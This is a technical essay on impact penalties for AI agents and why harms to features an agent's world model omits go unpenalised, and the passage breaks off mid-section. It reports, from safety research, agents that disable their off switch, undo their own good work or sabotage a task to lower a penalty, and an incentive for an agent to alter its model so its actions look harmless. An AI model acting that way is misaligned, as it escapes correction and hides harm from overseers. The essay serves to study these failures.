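# Harms to world features an AI agent's model does not represent

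## How an impact penalty is computed from an agent's own model

An impact penalty is subtracted from an AI agent's reward to discourage it from changing the world more than its task requires. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its path, and a penalty on change gives it one. The agent usually computes this penalty from its own model of the world, and any such model leaves things out. A factory agent's model might have no variable for the cleanliness of a nearby river, might represent clean and polluted water as the same, or might cover only the area inside the factory fence. In each case the agent could pollute the river without being penalized. This would be an unmodelled harm, which is damage to a feature of the world (one variable describing it, such as the river's cleanliness) that the agent's model omits, merges with other features, or cuts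 off in space or time.

### Agents, states and world models

Most work on impact penalties is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions earn reward. Its standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

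A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. In a gridworld, a small board of squares on which researchers test agents, the agent can usually read the whole state directly. A robot in a real building has only observations, such as camera images, and has to infer the rest. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, therefore distinguishes the true state $s_t$ from the observations $o_t$ and from an internal state $z_t$, which the agent's world model builds from past observations and actions. The model then predicts what will follow from $z_t$ under a given action. In the survey's example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view. If $z_t$ no longer includes the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, and the robot may take it.

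For an impact penalty, the world model is whatever the agent uses to predict the results of its actions. That use matters more than the model's origin, since engineers can write a model by hand, as a set of rules or a physics simulator, or the agent can learn one from data.

### Why designers penalise change in general

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an agent that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water because it is in the quickest path. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it. But the agent might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm beforehand. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so the agent may do a great deal of damage to them for a tiny advantage in its task.

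Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Low impact* gives two further reasons against relying on a list of forbidden effects. Which variables matter depends on human values, which are too intricate to write down completely. A list also goes out of date once the agent gains the ability to affect something new. The alternative is to make the agent disturb fewer variables, whichever they are. This uses a penalty on change as a rough stand-in for a penalty on harm, which assumes that unplanned change is bad on average. Amodei and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that the present state of things may already reflect what people prefer.

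### The general form and the choice of baseline

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a formula that covers most proposals. In slightly simplified notation it reads

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, s'_t).$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified for the task. The state $s'_t$ is the baseline, an imagined course of events that the agent compares with the actual one. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight of that deviation relative to the task reward.

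The weight $\lambda$ has to be low enough that the agent still makes the changes its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that could break a vase to save a little time with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable $\lambda$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds gained in the first case but not the large reward for the omelette in the second. Designers often start with a high $\lambda$, under which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent performs the task. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow, so a single reduction may take the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

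Choosing the baseline has proved at least as difficult. The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. The agent can record this state instead of predicting it, but the penalty then counts every later change against the agent, whatever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. With the starting state as baseline, two of the three penalties they tried led the agent to take the dish off the belt so that the customer could not eat it.

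An inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere, but it may have a reason to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase ends up broken in the baseline.

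*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with the result of skipping that one action. Once the agent has saved the vase, the baseline includes the intact vase, so putting it back does not reduce the penalty. But doing nothing is not always safe. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

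### Three measures of deviation

The most direct measure compares features. Designers choose functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N$, each of which turns a state into a number, and collect them in a vector $\Phi(s)$. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, give as one example

$$d_{\text{feat}}(s_t, s'_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s'_t)\|_\infty\right],$$

the expected size of the largest difference in any single feature. In plain words, the penalty grows with how different the described world looks. One early proposal, twenty billion questions, would use billions of features of this kind. For the robot and the vase, suppose there are only two: whether the vase is whole (1 or 0) and whether the floor is dry (1 or 0). Walking around the vase leaves both at 1 and costs nothing. Walking through it sends both to 0, a deviation of 1.

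Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, measures lost options. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The value is close to 1 if the agent can get there quickly and 0 if it cannot get there at all. The measure then averages the losses over all states:

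$$d_{RR} = \frac{\sum_{y} \text{loss}(y)}{|\mathcal{S}|}, \qquad \text{loss}(y) = \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{Reach}(s'_t; y) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t; y)\big).$$

The agent is penalized for every state that it could have reached from the baseline and can now reach less easily or not at all. Suppose the robot can stand on the left or right of the room and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states. The robot can reach all four while the vase is whole, but only two after breaking it. Without discounting, the deviation is therefore $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$.

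Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. It needs the notion of a Q-value. For a reward function $R_i$, the Q-value $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on acts as well as possible for $R_i$. It expresses how well the agent could do at a goal if it tried, which is the goal's attainable utility. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which the agent is not supposed to pursue, and an action $\varnothing$ that means doing nothing. Then

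$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|,$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The penalty applies to every change in the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, and the denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the arbitrary scale of the rewards.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and standing at the window, and doing nothing leaves their Q-values at 0.9 and 0.8. Walking through the vase changes them to 0 and 0.9, so the penalty is $0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0$, or about 0.59 after dividing by 1.7, the sum of the do-nothing values. Stepping around the vase changes them to 0.8 and 0.9, so the penalty is 0.2, or about 0.12 after scaling. Part of this smaller penalty comes from getting closer to the window, which harms nothing.

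Turner and colleagues deliberately penalise gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found in tests that, with an inaction baseline, the agent disabled its off switch when either measure penalised only decreases, but not when the measure penalised both increases and decreases.

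### Where the model enters

To evaluate an action before taking it, the agent needs two forecasts and a way to measure the distance between them. All three come from the agent's own model, because Arbital defines the penalty as the expected distance between two outcomes within whatever model the AI uses. The agent starts with its estimate of the present state, which already comes from the model, and then uses the model at four points in the calculation.

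1. It supplies the terms in which features and auxiliary goals are defined. Relative reachability sums over the states in $\mathcal{S}$. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary goals at random, each one assigning a number between 0 and 1 to every state in $\mathcal{S}$. Both methods take the list of states as given, and different lists lead to different penalties. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or as a constantly changing one, depending on the description.

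2. It predicts the baseline. Unless the baseline is the starting state, it is a course of events that never takes place, because the agent acts. The agent can later check its forecast of what its action would do against what happened. It cannot check in the same way what would have happened otherwise.

3. It predicts the action's result. For a distance between features, one forecast of the next state is enough. Relative reachability and AUP also require an estimate of what the agent could still reach or achieve from there, and that is a forecast over many steps and many possible policies.

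4. It looks ahead for delayed effects. If the robot sets a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later. To register the damage the agent has to run the model forward along both branches, usually on the assumption that it does nothing more in either, and compare the results further on.

Designers have to choose the terms in which impact is measured. Every action moves an enormous number of atoms, so a distance measured in atoms would be large for everything the agent does. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, made the same point about reachability in a 2021 interview with Krakovna, saying that if reaching a state meant returning every air molecule to its old position, the agent could never return to any state. Designers therefore use coarse-graining, which means treating different states of the world as one when the differences seem not to matter.

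Badly chosen penalty terms can distort an agent's behaviour even when all its forecasts are right. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The controller will prefer a reaction that releases a small amount of poison to one that releases a larger amount of oxygen.

An example from Turner and colleagues shows why looking ahead matters. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it disables the switch at once, it can stay on for good, which has a Q-value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so the Q-value of waiting is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, exactly 1 lower. Comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown would instead give a difference of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount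 factor of 0.996 that they used in their experiments. The version of AUP that learned its Q-values by trial and error, without a model to run forward, failed the gridworld test built on this situation.

That version also shows that the problem remains when an agent has no explicit simulator. A learned Q-value is still a prediction of what an action leads to, even though Wang and colleagues do not count a bare table of values as a world model. The agent stores that prediction under a state described in terms that somebody chose.

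### Perfect models in the tests, imperfect ones in use

The founding experiments mostly excluded model error. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The planning agents of Turner and colleagues also had perfect models, and looked nine steps ahead. These tests provide good evidence about baselines and measures of deviation, but little about agents that forecast wrongly and none about agents whose states lack the feature at risk. On AXRP, Krakovna listed partially observable environments, and penalties defined over an agent's own learned representations, among the work still to do. Some later systems have moved in that direction. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), the agent computes an AUP-type penalty, with a stepwise inaction baseline,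 from Q-values it estimates in imagined situations.

Naiff and Goel concluded that no agent will ever have access to the true dynamics of the universe, so an agent in the real world must compute both the baseline and the deviation from it on an imperfect model. They saw two problems. First, as the agent learns and its model changes, its measure of impact may drift away from what people mean by "impact". Second, the agent has an incentive to alter its model so that its actions appear harmless. To their knowledge, the literature on how both problems affect impact penalties was lacking, and they considered the problems as important as the choice of baseline and measure.

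In late 2026 there still seems to be little work on these questions for impact penalties, though research on faulty world models in general has grown quickly. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) proposes a test close to what a penalty needs. The test changes the first action in a sequence and compares the difference this makes in a simulator with the difference the learned model predicts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a broader result. If an agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies, its model ranks at least one pair of them in the wrong order, unless it ranks them all exactly as the true dynamics do or gives them all the same value. The theorem holds the reward function fixed and assumes that the model and the world have the same set of states. Neither assumption fits an unmodelled harm, because an impact penalty makes the reward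 depend on the model's forecasts, and a model that omits a feature has fewer states than the world.

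## Why the penalty misses what the model leaves out

When a model leaves out a feature, some of its states each represent several world states. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe a factory and its surroundings, and the agent's model includes seven of them. The world then has 1,024 possible states and the model has 128, so each model state covers eight world states. An impact penalty calculated from the model cannot depend on which of the eight is the real one. On this view, neither better tuning nor a better measure of impact would fix the problem, because the penalty would still be calculated from the same model.

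### A many-to-one map from world to model

Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of world states and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of model states, and let $\phi$ map each world state to the model state that represents it. The feature functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N$ of a feature-based penalty together form one such map.

An agent in world state $w$ works from $\phi(w)$. For each action $a$, its model produces a forecast $\hat{T}(\cdot \mid \phi(w), a)$, which gives a probability for every model state that might come next. The penalty is some measure $D$ of how far this forecast lies from the forecast for doing nothing:

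$$P(a) = D\big(\hat{T}(\cdot \mid \phi(w), a),\; \hat{T}(\cdot \mid \phi(w), \varnothing)\big).$$

Now take two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with the same forecast. One may poison a river and the other leave it clean, but $D$ receives the same inputs in both cases, so $P(a_1) = P(a_2)$. The difference between the agent's total rewards for the two actions is then

$$\big[R(a_1) - \lambda P(a_1)\big] - \big[R(a_2) - \lambda P(a_2)\big] = R(a_1) - R(a_2).$$

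For any value of the weight $\lambda$, the agent ranks the two actions by task reward alone, as it would with no penalty.

Changing the measure of deviation does not help, because relative reachability and the auxiliary goals of attainable utility preservation both refer only to states in $\mathcal{M}$. If a designer adds a thousand random goals, both actions will serve each of them equally well. Looking further ahead does not help either, because the model predicts each later step from the one before. Two branches that start from the same forecast therefore stay identical as long as the agent takes the same later actions in both.

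Even the twenty billion questions proposal has this limitation. Naiff and Goel list the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange among the features it might use. A list that long would leave out far fewer harms, but two worlds with the same answer to every question would still receive the same penalty.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the forecasts must match. If fouling the river also changes something in the model, such as the number of complaints that reach the factory, the two penalties can differ. Second, the penalty must depend on an action only through the forecast for that action. The argument does not apply to a rule that forbids the agent to open a particular valve, but whoever writes that rule must already know what the valve does.

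The map $\phi$ can merge starting situations as well as outcomes. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents trained in a simulator with fewer features than the real world, so that many real states correspond to each simulator state. In the paper's example, a driving simulator contains no emergency vehicles. An agent trained there cannot distinguish a road with an ambulance from a road without one, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the simulator would not help, because the two roads would still look the same to the agent.

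Their agents had no impact penalty, but their definition of a blind spot shows why such a penalty is hard to test. They call a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that correspond to it. One bad report is therefore enough to prove a blind spot. Testers can't rule one out even after a hundred good reports, because the action may be harmful in the next real state that corresponds to the same simulator state.

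### Four ways to lose a harm

Two forecasts can coincide for different reasons, and the reasons call for different repairs.

The model may leave out the harmed feature. In the earlier example of the robot and the vase, breaking the vase gave a relative-reachability deviation of 0.5. If the model has no variable for the vase, it has only two states, with the robot on the left or the right of the room. Both are still reachable after the vase breaks, so the deviation is 0. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), says that such gaps are common because an agent's representation of the world may include only what matters for its task.

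The penalty may miss a feature that has been merged with others. At the chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues imagined, a kilogram of poison counts the same as a kilogram of oxygen. The plant's controller may well be able to distinguish the two chemicals, but that does not help if the penalty uses only their mass. Features can be merged at any step between the world and the final penalty value.

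Designers often merge features deliberately and with good reason. In another example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop does better with broad totals than with a separate model of every customer. But a model of total sales cannot represent one customer losing and another gaining.

The harm may lie beyond the model's range in space or time. A model that ends at the factory fence leaves out everything beyond it. Limits in time are harder to spot. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the original form of attainable utility preservation compares its two branches at a single later step, and so misses any effect that begins after that step. Their version adds up the effects at all later steps, giving step $k$ the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. A harm that starts at step $K$ and never ends then gets a share $\gamma^K$ of the total weight. Suppose $\gamma$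 is 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used, and each step lasts one day. Contamination that takes ten years to reach a well would count less than one two-millionth as much as the same contamination today.

Some time limit on the penalty is hard to avoid. Naiff and Goel observe that almost any action changes the distant future. Lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so a different person is born. A penalty on all these effects would be large for everything the agent did. Naiff and Goel conclude that the penalty should cover only effects the agent can to some extent predict, over a period long enough to include delayed ones. Such a penalty would exclude slow harms that the model cannot predict, along with the chance effects.

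Finally, the model may represent the feature but not the action's effect on it. Suppose the model distinguishes a clean river from a dirty one but doesn't link the factory's process to the river. It then predicts the same clean river whether the factory runs the process or does nothing, so the penalty is zero. The error is in the prediction, since $\phi$ does distinguish the two worlds.

The agent may later observe that the river is dirty. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, this observation comes too late, because the next comparison starts from a river that is already dirty in both branches. But the agent at least has data from which it could learn the missing link, whereas it has no such data about a feature for which it has no variable.

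All four forms of unmodelled harm differ from harm that the model represents but the penalty still misses. The penalty misses represented harm either because the damage leaves the agent's own options unchanged or because a gain cancels the loss.

### A cheap process and a safe one

For example, a factory agent can make its product by a cheap process that fouls the groundwater, which earns a task reward of 1, or by a safe process that does not, which earns 0.9. Doing nothing earns 0.

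The penalty tracks three auxiliary goals: having the product, having clean water, and having an unspent unit of raw material. Each goal scores 1 if the agent can still attain it and 0 if not. If the agent does nothing, all three score 1, since it can make the product later. Both processes use up the only unit of raw material. The penalty is the average change in the scores from doing nothing, which equals the scaled penalty in attainable utility preservation because every do-nothing score is 1.

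If the model includes water, the cheap process loses two of the three goals and the safe process loses one. If the model omits water, the agent has only two goals, the product and the raw material, and each process loses one of them.

| Choice | Task reward | Penalty with water in the model | Penalty without water in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap process | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Safe process | 0.9 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
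| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With water in the model, the totals are $1 - 2\lambda/3$ for the cheap process and $0.9 - \lambda/3$ for the safe one. The agent picks the safe process when $\lambda$ is between 0.3 and 2.7, because it beats the cheap process above 0.3 and beats doing nothing below 2.7. The upper limit is nine times the lower one, so the designer has a comfortable margin when choosing $\lambda$.

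When the model leaves out water, the totals are $1 - \lambda/2$ for the cheap process and $0.9 - \lambda/2$ for the safe one. The cheap process scores 0.1 higher at every value of $\lambda$, so the agent never chooses the safe one. It uses the cheap process up to $\lambda = 2$ and does nothing above that.

The size of the gap in task reward hardly matters. If the safe process earned 0.999999 instead of 0.9, the agent would still choose the cheap one for every $\lambda$ below 2. If the model included water, a tiny $\lambda$ would be enough to make the agent choose the safe process.

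Tuning $\lambda$ the usual way, by starting high and lowering it, would not reveal the problem. The agent starts work just below 2.7 with the safe process if the model includes water, and just below 2 with the cheap process if it doesn't. In both cases the designer sees an idle agent start working at a moderate penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma in their chemical plant example, where a high $\lambda$ shuts down production and a lower one leaves a risk of toxic waste.

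### When the penalty causes the harm

In that example, the agent would have chosen the cheap process with or without the penalty. A penalty can also make things worse. Suppose the safe process now earns the higher task reward, 1, but uses up a filter, which the model represents. The cheap process earns 0.9 and needs no filter, but it dumps its waste into water that the model omits. The auxiliary goals are having the product and having an unused filter.

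The safe process loses one of the two goals, so its penalty is 1/2 and its total is $1 - \lambda/2$. Dumping loses neither goal, so its total is 0.9 whatever the value of $\lambda$. Without a penalty the agent chooses the safe process, but it dumps once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2.

A very high $\lambda$ does not stop the dumping, because the penalty for it is zero. Unlike in the first example, the agent never resorts to doing nothing. A cautious designer who starts with a high $\lambda$ will see the agent perform its task with a measured impact of zero, and will have no reason to change anything. If clean water were a third goal, each process would lose one of three goals and the two penalties would be equal. The agent would then use the filter for every $\lambda$ up to 3.

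The same thing can happen wherever protection uses up resources such as filters, energy, storage space or time. Engineers are likely to model these resources because they affect production. If the model includes them but not what they protect, the agent is penalized for the impact of protecting it but not for the harm of leaving it unprotected.

Both examples use chosen numbers, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. If unmodelled effects were as likely to be good as bad, an agent that ignored them might do little damage on average. Work on objectives that omit part of what people value gives a reason to expect worse.

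### Objectives that omit what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by $L$ attributes, each of which people would like more of. Resources are limited, so people cannot have as much of every attribute as they would like. A robot improves the world step by step as measured by a proxy, an objective that includes only $J$ of the $L$ attributes.

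Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box that raises the proxy by whatever route it finds, so it can harm an omitted attribute without representing it. For example, a factory agent with no variable for water can discover that skipping a treatment step raises production, without representing where the waste goes. Unmodelled effects are unlikely to be neutral on average, because maintaining an omitted attribute takes resources, and an agent that gains nothing from the attribute benefits from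 withdrawing them.

An attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, as they acknowledge. Their second theorem gives the condition under which it becomes one. Write $U(s)$ for the value people place on state $s$, and $C(s) \leq 0$ for the states that resources allow. The condition is that the set

$$\{s : C(s) \leq 0 \text{ and } U(s) \geq u\}$$

is compact for every level $u$. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level $u$, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings the true value down to $u$ or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy escapes this guarantee of ruin.

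The theorem also assumes that $U$ and $C$ are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, that the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and that the robot maximizes the proxy. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical conditions, make the sets compact. The requirement on how far an attribute can fall matters in practice because the theorem does not predict ruin if groundwater can only get moderately dirty, or if people can tolerate the worst case.

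They illustrate the setting with a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the sum of the four squared amounts cannot exceed 100. The best division is 5 of each, for a total value of 20. A proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement is highest when those two are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are 0, which lowers the total value to about 14.1.

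Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then consider a robot that minimises its impact by somehow holding every unmentioned attribute at exactly its starting value. They also assume that the proxy equals the true value when those attributes are frozen. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain for people, so the ruinous outcome cannot occur. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, and the difficulty is in satisfying the assumptions. They cite relative reachability as one of the early attempts to hold the attributes fixed, and describe the task as avoiding impact on "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

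An impact penalty can hold steady only the attributes its model represents, so it does not meet the supposition if the model leaves any out. The second theorem does not automatically apply to a penalised agent, because it requires an objective that keeps rising as each attribute it includes increases. A penalty grows with each change and may make the agent stop early.

But as long as the agent still wants more product, it needs resources to make it. Suppose each unit of product requires one unit of water, either from a reservoir that the model includes or from an aquifer that it omits. Without a penalty, the agent has no preference between them. If the penalty counts the reservoir's level, any $\lambda$ above zero makes the agent prefer the aquifer. The agent then takes less from modelled attributes and more from unmodelled ones, as in the filter example.

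Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a robot whose proxy objective a person keeps revising. If the robot can waste resources without limit, the person can guarantee nothing better than no gain, by switching it off at once. If it wastes nothing, the person can guarantee some improvement by listing the attributes that currently matter most and updating the list before the world has changed too much. Adding the impact restriction makes the process converge on the best possible state. In this version the person sees the whole state, including the attributes that the robot's objective leaves out.

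### How much a safe objective would have to specify

One response to all this is to specify more. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much more would be necessary. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy reward $\hat{r}$ in place of the true reward $r^*$. Both rewards depend only on outcomes, which is what they mean by consequentialist. Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information about $r^*$ that $\hat{r}$ must carry if the agent is to perform above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$:

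$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p} \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, q\big).$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. The quantity $q$ reflects how well things go, by people's standards, when such an agent maximises an arbitrary objective. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between two coin flips with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $q$. It grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because that outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to list many alternatives.

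Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries. These are guesses, and the bound depends heavily on them. With a threshold of 0.5, $q$ at 0.01 and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer than in this example, or particular ones are far harder to attain.

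The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. People's values are more orderly than this. A preference for clean water, for example, covers an enormous number of outcomes. A second theorem allows for clusters of outcomes with the same value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be very large. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

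Their result does not apply directly to impact penalties, which they do not analyse. They assume that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. A penalty relative to a baseline breaks this assumption, because its value depends on what would have happened in the environment without the agent. If leaving things alone is safe, a forecast of what happens when the agent does nothing identifies a safe outcome without the designer having to describe it. This may be the best argument for impact penalties as a class, but the forecast can supply this information only about features that the model contains.

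The paper usefully distinguishes unmodelled harm from harm caused by an incomplete objective. Its agent has a complete picture of the world but an incomplete objective, and the danger comes from its competence. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and does little harm, whereas a highly capable one with an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world to achieve it. In unmodelled harm, the agent's picture of the world is incomplete, and the penalty has the same gap. To protect groundwater, an agent needs both a model that predicts what happens to the water and an objective that gives clean water some weight.

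Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can make even a poorly specified reward useful. Their method penalises the agent for departing from a default mix of policies. The argument from $\phi$ doesn't apply to this penalty, because it depends directly on the agent's choices rather than on a forecast of their results. But the penalty doesn't identify the harmful choice. Suppose the default gives the cheap and safe processes equal odds, and the pressure to optimise is 1 in their formula. The agent would then pick the cheap process about 52% of the time. That is better than always picking it, but only because the reward has less influence on the agent's choice.

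### Methods that assume an observable harm

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by properties such as severity, reversibility and observability. An agent may observe a side effect fully, partially or not at all, depending on its sensors and how it represents the world. The researchers distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as harmful. A robot may register the scratch it made on a wall without any indication that people mind.

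The four ways a model can leave out a harm differ in whether the agent can observe the damage. If a feature is absent or merged with others, the agent cannot observe it. If the causal link is missing, or the effect comes after the model's horizon, the agent may observe the damage once it has happened. An impact penalty has to predict the damage before the agent acts, so being able to observe it is not enough.

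The survey also tabulates ten methods for avoiding side effects. In the later journal version, Saisubramanian and colleagues list six of them as handling observable side effects:

- relative reachability, and a later method by Krakovna and colleagues that rewards an agent for staying able to perform future tasks;
- attainable utility preservation in its original form;
- two methods by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which the agent asks a person which features it may change;
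- a method by Shah and colleagues that infers people's preferences from the state in which the agent finds the world.

The last three do not penalise distance from a baseline, so the assumption is not unique to impact penalties. An agent cannot ask for permission to change a feature it does not represent.

The table lists the other four methods as indifferent to observability. One of them, by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, learns a penalty from outside feedback, which may be the agent's only sign that a side effect occurred. Another is a later version of attainable utility preservation for more complex environments. The 2020 preprint by Saisubramanian and colleagues also labels the original method as indifferent, but the paper's journal version changed that label to "observable".

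The survey's text is more consistent than its tables. Both versions of the survey say that the attainable-utility and future-task methods assume a representation of the world good enough to calculate the deviations, and so do not directly apply where that representation does not match the environment. The argument from $\phi$ supports this reading for the later attainable-utility penalty too, because that penalty still compares how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goals, and the agent can estimate this only in terms of what it represents.

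## People, distant places and slow ecological change

Someone has to measure each feature in a model, the agent needs data to learn how the feature behaves, and planning gets slower as the number of states grows. A competent designer therefore keeps only the features the task needs, and an impact penalty computed from the resulting model cannot count damage to anything left out. People who play no part in the task are easy to leave out, as are places beyond the site and ecological processes that take years.

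### People the model describes only in part

Saisubramanian and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose designers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. It may still drive through a puddle at full speed and soak somebody on the pavement. They trace this to the limited scope of the car's model, which does not account for how undesirable the splash is.

An AI-driven car might splash a pedestrian because of a gap in its reward or a gap in its model. If the model predicts the wet coat and only the reward ignores it, an impact penalty would help, because a wet coat is a change. But the model may include only pedestrians' positions and speeds, which are all the car needs to avoid hitting them, and leave out whether they are dry. It then predicts the same position for the pedestrian whether or not the car slows down, so the penalty for the splash is zero.

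In an incident reported in 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, it mistook her hair for dust. The robot's model did not represent a person lying on the floor, and it grouped her hair with the dirt it was there to remove. An impact penalty computed from the same categories would not have helped, because the task requires removing dust and any designer would set the penalty low enough to allow that.

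The problem with hair became known only after the machines were in use in Asia. Saisubramanian and colleagues give cultural differences between developers and users as one reason testing misses such effects. They also point out that designers generally test carefully for catastrophes, so less dramatic harms turn up later. They conjecture that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not to make a company withdraw the product.

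Some models include people only as a quantity. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of simulated environments, drawn from practical problems, for testing learning agents. In one of them, an agent controls a lift that takes office workers to the ground floor at the end of the day. When the queue on a floor reaches its limit, which is three people by default, new arrivals take the stairs. The agent is penalised only for people who are waiting or riding, so a worker on crutches who has to take the stairs adds nothing to the penalty. This simplification is harmless in a benchmark and helps keep the problem small enough for simple learning methods, but a real lift controller built the same way would also fail to count people who have to take the stairs.

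The harm in all these cases is small because few people are exposed at a time, but it could be much larger. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant on a river that supplies drinking water to 500,000 people downstream. Its model covers reactor temperatures, energy use, stocks and the substances for which the plant has legal discharge limits. The agent finds a setting that saves energy but releases slightly more of a by-product that has no legal limit, so the model does not include it. If the by-product gives one in 10,000 of those people a serious illness each year, 50 people a year fall ill.

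None of the people who drink the water appears in the plant's data. If the water gives them a common illness, doctors may not notice 50 extra cases, let alone connect them to the plant. The size of the harm depends on how many people drink the water, so the agent only has to be good at running reactors to cause it. This is a reason to doubt the argument that an agent with a bad model cannot do much damage.

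### Places beyond the site, the market or the sensors

Designers usually limit a model to what they have data on, what they are responsible for and what affects the task. A warehouse robot's model can include a door the robot props open but leave out the cold store behind it, which warms up overnight. If the robot never enters the cold store, none of its observations will show that the food has spoiled.

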